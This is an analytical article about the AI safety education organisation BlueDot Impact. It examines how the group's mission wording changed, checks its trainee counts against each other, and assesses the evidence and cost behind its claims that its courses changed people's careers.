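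BlueDot moved from Cambridge to London in 2023 and later worked from LISA, an office it shared with other AI safety organisations. In July 2025 it planned to expand to Washington DC and the San Francisco Bay Area, but only the Bay Area expansion appears in its later accounts of itself. BlueDot advertised for a head of operations to find and furnish a San Francisco headquarters in early 2026, though Incubator Week was still in London that May. By November it had moved its headquarters to San Francisco and kept a London office. *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes Erwan as mentoring would-be founders in the Bay Area.

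### What BlueDot said it was for

BlueDot has reworded its mission almost every year:

| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | BlueDot Impact, founding announcement | "solving some of the world's most pressing problems" |
| Autumn 2023 | Bernardi | "solve the world's most pressing but neglected problems" |
| Report on 2023 | BlueDot Impact | "decision-makers are equipped to ensure powerful new technologies benefit all of humanity" |
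| Mid-2024 | BlueDot Impact, appeal to donors | "equipping decision-makers in industry and government" |
| Spring 2025 | BlueDot Impact, job advertisement | "ensure humanity safely navigates the transition to transformative AI" |
| June 2025 | Good Ventures, grant record | "build the workforce needed to safely navigate transformative AI" |
| Late 2026 | BlueDot Impact, *About us* | "build the workforce that protects humanity" |

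BlueDot gave up one of its two original subjects when it narrowed its focus from the world's problems to AI and biology. In late 2022 Erwan described it as an education project with courses on "many different global problems", which was no longer true a year later.

The turn to decision-makers looks more like a change of wording. BlueDot did write training materials for British policymakers, and it filled the pandemics pilot with working professionals. But the alignment course kept taking engineers and students, and many of the graduates BlueDot cited to donors in 2024 were technical staff at AI companies. BlueDot also had reason to stress its students' influence when it was asking for $5M.

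BlueDot's aim predated its use of the word "workforce". The 2022 announcement already included the goal of increasing the number of people working on important problems, and BlueDot wrote in its report on 2023 that its impact depended on what graduates went on to do. BlueDot did more towards this aim beyond teaching after 2025, and most of that work came after the slogan. In July 2025 it advertised for a governance specialist who would spend 30% of the job designing training and another 30% placing graduates. By late 2026 only seven of the 20 staff belonged to the courses team, while nine worked on programmes, grants and "talent investing".

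In late 2025 BlueDot wrote that about 2,000 people worked full time on AI safety and that the field needed 100,000 by 2030 "to prevent worst-case scenarios". The field would have to more than double every year to reach that number. This target is separate from the 100,000 beginners a year that BlueDot had hoped to teach.

BlueDot offered no calculation for the 100,000 figure. The closest it came was an earlier claim that each of the five defensive layers needs dozens of specialisations, from treaty negotiators to chip security experts. Even with 50 specialisations in every layer, the field would need 400 people in each specialisation to reach 100,000, and BlueDot has published no such count. In early 2026 it argued more loosely that the safety workforce was growing dangerously slowly compared with AI itself, which is a reason to want more people but doesn't establish how many are needed.

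After its first incubator week, BlueDot wrote that more people wanted to work on AI safety than existing organisations could absorb. If so, training another 98,000 people to meet its target would achieve little without new employers and money for salaries, which is a good argument for the incubator and seed grants. In early 2026 BlueDot asked more than ten AI safety organisations about hiring and reported that they most wanted people who could "hit the ground running". A 25-hour course can't do much to prepare people for that on its own, but eight full-time weeks in San Francisco might do more.

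## What the figures on graduates show

BlueDot can show that thousands of people take its courses and that about a third of one early class now works in AI safety. Its evidence that the courses led graduates into the field is much weaker, because it has never published a comparison with similar people who didn't take a course.

### How many people BlueDot has trained

BlueDot Impact's timeline lists 400 participants for 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. It gives no figure for 2025, and the "over 10,000" under 2026 is a running total. In a June 2024 appeal to donors, BlueDot Impact said it had trained 800 people in 2023, not 900. If the appeal left out the 100 professionals on the 2023 pandemics pilot, that would explain the difference.

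The running totals are harder to reconcile:

| Date | Source | Total since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | BlueDot Impact, report on 2023 | over 2,000 "graduated" from AI safety courses |
| June 2024 | BlueDot Impact, appeal to donors | 2,000 "trained" |
| March 2026 | BlueDot Impact, home page | more than 6,000 "alumni" |
| Spring 2026 | BlueDot Impact, recruitment notice | over 7,000 "trained" |
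| Late 2026 | BlueDot Impact, *About us* | over 10,000 "have taken" courses |

The timeline adds up to only 1,300 people by the end of 2023, about 700 fewer than the number of graduates BlueDot claimed in March 2024. Courses that started in early 2024 could account for some of the difference, but courses lasted 12 weeks at the time, so few of those students would have finished by then.

The timeline also implies that BlueDot had trained about 4,800 people by the end of 2024. If the total had reached just over 7,000 by spring 2026, it trained around 2,200 people in about 15 months, although it had forecast 5,000 for 2025 alone. It may have fallen short because it was rebuilding its courses that year with a staff of five. Growth then picked up sharply, with about 3,000 more people trained by November 2026.

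BlueDot uses "trained", "graduated" and "alumni" more or less interchangeably. It kept no reliable record of who attended in 2022, so it can't be much more precise about its earliest students. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67% of participants came to the eighth session, down from 71% in the March round. Half completed a project, up from 36%. Staff rated 56% of the submitted projects as high quality, so about 28% of participants produced a high-quality project, compared with 15% in March.

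Bernardi has said that BlueDot's average completion rate is about 75%, compared with roughly 20% for large open online courses. If 10,000 is the number of people who enrolled, about 7,000 probably finished.

None of these totals seems to include people who study BlueDot's curriculum elsewhere. About 100 local groups, including ones at Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, have run their own versions without active encouragement from BlueDot. One in Christchurch, New Zealand, had around nine people a week on an eight-week course. If that is typical, the groups would reach about 900 people each time they all ran the course. This is decent evidence that organisers find the curriculum useful, since they spend many hours on a course they could have designed differently.

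### The 2021 participant survey

EA Cambridge surveyed participants after the summer 2021 round, and 83 of the 168 replied. On average, they reported a 10% increase in their likelihood of pursuing a career in AI safety. Erwan didn't specify whether this meant ten percentage points, which would take someone from 40% to 50%, or a tenth, which would take them to 44%.

About half the class didn't answer. People who had dropped out or lost interest were probably less likely to fill in a form about the course. If the average increase was ten points among those who answered, and the 85 who didn't had not changed their minds, the average increase for the whole class would be about five points.

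The survey also waited until the course was over to ask for both the before and after likelihoods. Erwan chose this because applicants might exaggerate their interest to get a place. The worry was reasonable, but people who have just spent weeks on a subject may misremember how interested they were at the start, and may want to feel that the time was well spent. Asking before the course, in a separate form with no bearing on admission, would have reduced both problems.

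Other answers better show what the course did. About 42% of respondents had become more concerned about risks from AI, 49% had not changed their view and 5% were less concerned. One participant said they would probably have got to most of the readings eventually, but that the course had brought especially valuable ones forward by months or years. Another, who had considered a career in AI safety on and off for five years, became more certain that it was not right for them. This could be a good result for that person and for the field, but it would count as a failure if the course were judged by the number of career changes.

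### What happened to the January 2022 class

BlueDot's best evidence is an analysis of what became of the people it accepted for the alignment course in January 2022. BlueDot calls this class its second, not counting the pilot. Erwan published the analysis on 20 May 2024, according to BlueDot's list of posts, three weeks before the appeal for $5M that relied on it.

The organisers received 450 applications and made 342 offers. From the application forms and CVs, BlueDot Impact judged that 18 people, or 5%, already worked on AI safety. Two years later, it searched for everyone's LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts, and sent a survey. It concluded that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%. In the appeal, BlueDot described the same people as working in "impactful AI safety roles", a stronger claim than the analysis tested.

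The design counts everyone who received an offer, including people who may never have attended, which avoids inflating the results by leaving out those who quit. Public profiles also cover people who didn't answer the survey. A move into a full-time job is much better evidence than a stated intention.

The comparison can't show how many of the 105 additional people moved because of the course. They had applied for a course on AI alignment, so many were probably already on their way into the field. The field also grew a great deal between the two dates. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the UK's AI Safety Institute, where some graduates went to work, did not exist when they applied. Bernardi, who ran the course with Erwan, acknowledged in 2024 that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so its organisers can never know which later steps it caused.

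BlueDot tried to separate the two. Of the 105, 85 had already said they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. BlueDot believed that "most of the 20" would not otherwise have entered the field, but its conclusion counted all 20. On BlueDot's own judgement, the course changed the careers of between 11 and 20 people, or 3% to 6% of the class. That is far less than the rise from 5% to 37% suggests, though still a lot for a part-time online course.

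If some 2021 applicants overstated their interest to get a place, as Erwan worried, a few of the 85 may belong with the 20, which would make the course's effect larger. The rest may also have benefited by starting sooner. If the course brought each of the 85 into the field six months early, it added about 42 years of work, roughly as much as the 20 could have done in the two years after they applied. BlueDot reports that survey respondents described starting sooner, but it does not estimate by how many months.

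### A comparison BlueDot could make

BlueDot turned down 108 applicants for the 2022 course and could have searched for them online in the same way. They were presumably weaker on average, so the comparison would favour the course, but a small difference would still have been informative. If a quarter of the rejected applicants had also found work in AI safety, it would be hard to credit the course with most of the 105.

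A more careful version would compare only applicants just above and just below the cut-off for admission, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. It relies on the assumption that a difference of a point or two in an application score is mostly noise, so the two groups should be similar except that one took the course. An evaluation specialist proposed it in 2026 after auditing 17 AI safety training programmes, including BlueDot. None had published any comparison group, and only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims.

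Some people who work on these programmes replied that a few exceptional participants account for most of the benefit, and that a study of borderline applicants would miss them. The evaluator answered that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right. BlueDot could use a study of applicants near the cut-off to decide whether to admit more people, but not to measure the value of the whole course.

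BlueDot is unusually well placed to do this because it takes thousands of students a year. Most of the other programmes take a few dozen people at a time, which is too few for a precise answer. BlueDot could even fill its borderline places by lottery. MATS staff have objected to randomising theirs because volunteer mentors choose whom they work with, but BlueDot's students don't depend on a mentor in that way.

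### The cost of a career change

The 2022 course cost about £440 per student, or £150,000 for all 342. That comes to £1,400 for each of the 105 people who entered the field, and about £7,500 for each of the 20 whose careers BlueDot thought it had changed. If "most of the 20" means only 11, the cost per person is nearly £14,000.

Costs then rose to £1,200 per student in 2023, according to BlueDot, which expected them to fall to £550 in 2024 as automation and full-time facilitators let it teach more people. If the later courses led students to change careers at the 2022 rate of 20 in 342, each change would have cost about £20,500 in 2023 and £9,400 in 2024. BlueDot taught 3,500 people in 2024, more than the 3,000 it had forecast, so the cost per student may well have fallen as planned, but BlueDot doesn't seem to have published the actual figure.

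These figures are rough, and assuming a constant rate may be too generous. BlueDot argues that its courses have become much better since 2022, when staff recruited facilitators with last-minute messages. But a course that takes thousands of people may have a smaller share who are ready to change career than one that takes a few hundred. A proper estimate would need to include the full cost, including salaries, follow up a later class, and consider whether employers would have found someone equally good without BlueDot. Even at £20,000, a real career change could be cheap compared with a researcher's annual salary.

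### The claim that 25% find impactful roles

BlueDot Impact says on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It doesn't define an impactful role or explain how it got the number. The same claim was on the page in March 2026, when BlueDot had 6,000 alumni rather than the current 10,000.

A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500 people. In October 2026, in a podcast listed by BlueDot Impact, Erwan estimated that "two to three thousand" people were working full time on making AI go well. If both figures were right, BlueDot's graduates would make up most or all of the field. On its page for the technical course, BlueDot Impact claims only that "100s" of the people it has trained now do such work, which is much easier to believe.

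The 25% figure could still be true of a smaller group, such as graduates of one recent course or survey respondents. It could also include people in biosecurity jobs or short fellowships, or people who use what they learned in an existing career. Without a definition, it is weaker evidence than the 2022 analysis, which at least gave a method and a denominator.

BlueDot Impact wrote in spring 2026 that hundreds of its graduates worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Some may have worked there before taking a course, since BlueDot told donors in 2024 that it had trained technical staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

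### Criticism of the results

No independent study of BlueDot's effect on careers appears to have been published, though Coefficient Giving may have done one privately. MATS staff say the funder has investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results, and they expect it did the same for other large grantees. After the 2026 audit, ML4Good, another training programme, published an impact assessment that it had previously used only to apply for funding. BlueDot has made no comparable response.

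The most serious criticism is that the field may have too few jobs for the people it trains. One organisation received 670 applications for a single role. By one estimate, research fellowships alone would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about as many as the whole field employed. If a BlueDot graduate takes a job that would otherwise have gone to an equally good candidate, the graduate benefits without the field growing. Some employers also screen for familiarity with the community's vocabulary and programmes, which a BlueDot course is well suited to provide, whether or not it makes someone better at the job.

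Erwan still calls talent the bottleneck. BlueDot responds to the shortage of jobs by advising newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from the vacancies, and it funds some of them to do so. Those who see a shortage of talent and those who see a shortage of jobs may both be partly right, because employers seem to lack experienced managers and mentors more than junior researchers. A placement rate for all graduates would not show whether BlueDot is supplying the people who are scarce.

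Another criticism is that the courses draw on a narrow group. In the 2021 survey, 82% of respondents were male and 70% were white, and the median age was 24. In *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) found that most people still came through referrals and that paid advertising had done poorly. Referrals tend to bring in people similar to those already taking the courses. BlueDot has tested advertisements on several sites, and by mid-2024 it had students from 120 countries. In 2025, Li-Lian Ang discussed on Into AI Safety how BlueDot tries to reduce elitism and echo chambers. More recent figures on who takes the courses would show whether these efforts have worked.

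A shared curriculum can also spread shared assumptions, especially when 100 other groups copy it. One participant in 2021 thought the AI safety community was too insular and needed more contact with other disciplines. Bernardi has defended a common framework, arguing that outsiders can criticise a field more easily once someone has set out its ideas in one place. The 2025 courses partly address the objection by including competing views on how to control AI.

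Early critics also feared that the course would encourage people to build AGI instead of making it safe. Bernardi replied that most applicants wanted to work on safety, and that after ChatGPT the course could add little to the attention AGI was already getting. The second argument is stronger, given Erwan's doubts about what people write in applications. BlueDot could test the concern by reporting how many of its graduates at AI companies work on safety and how many on making models more capable.
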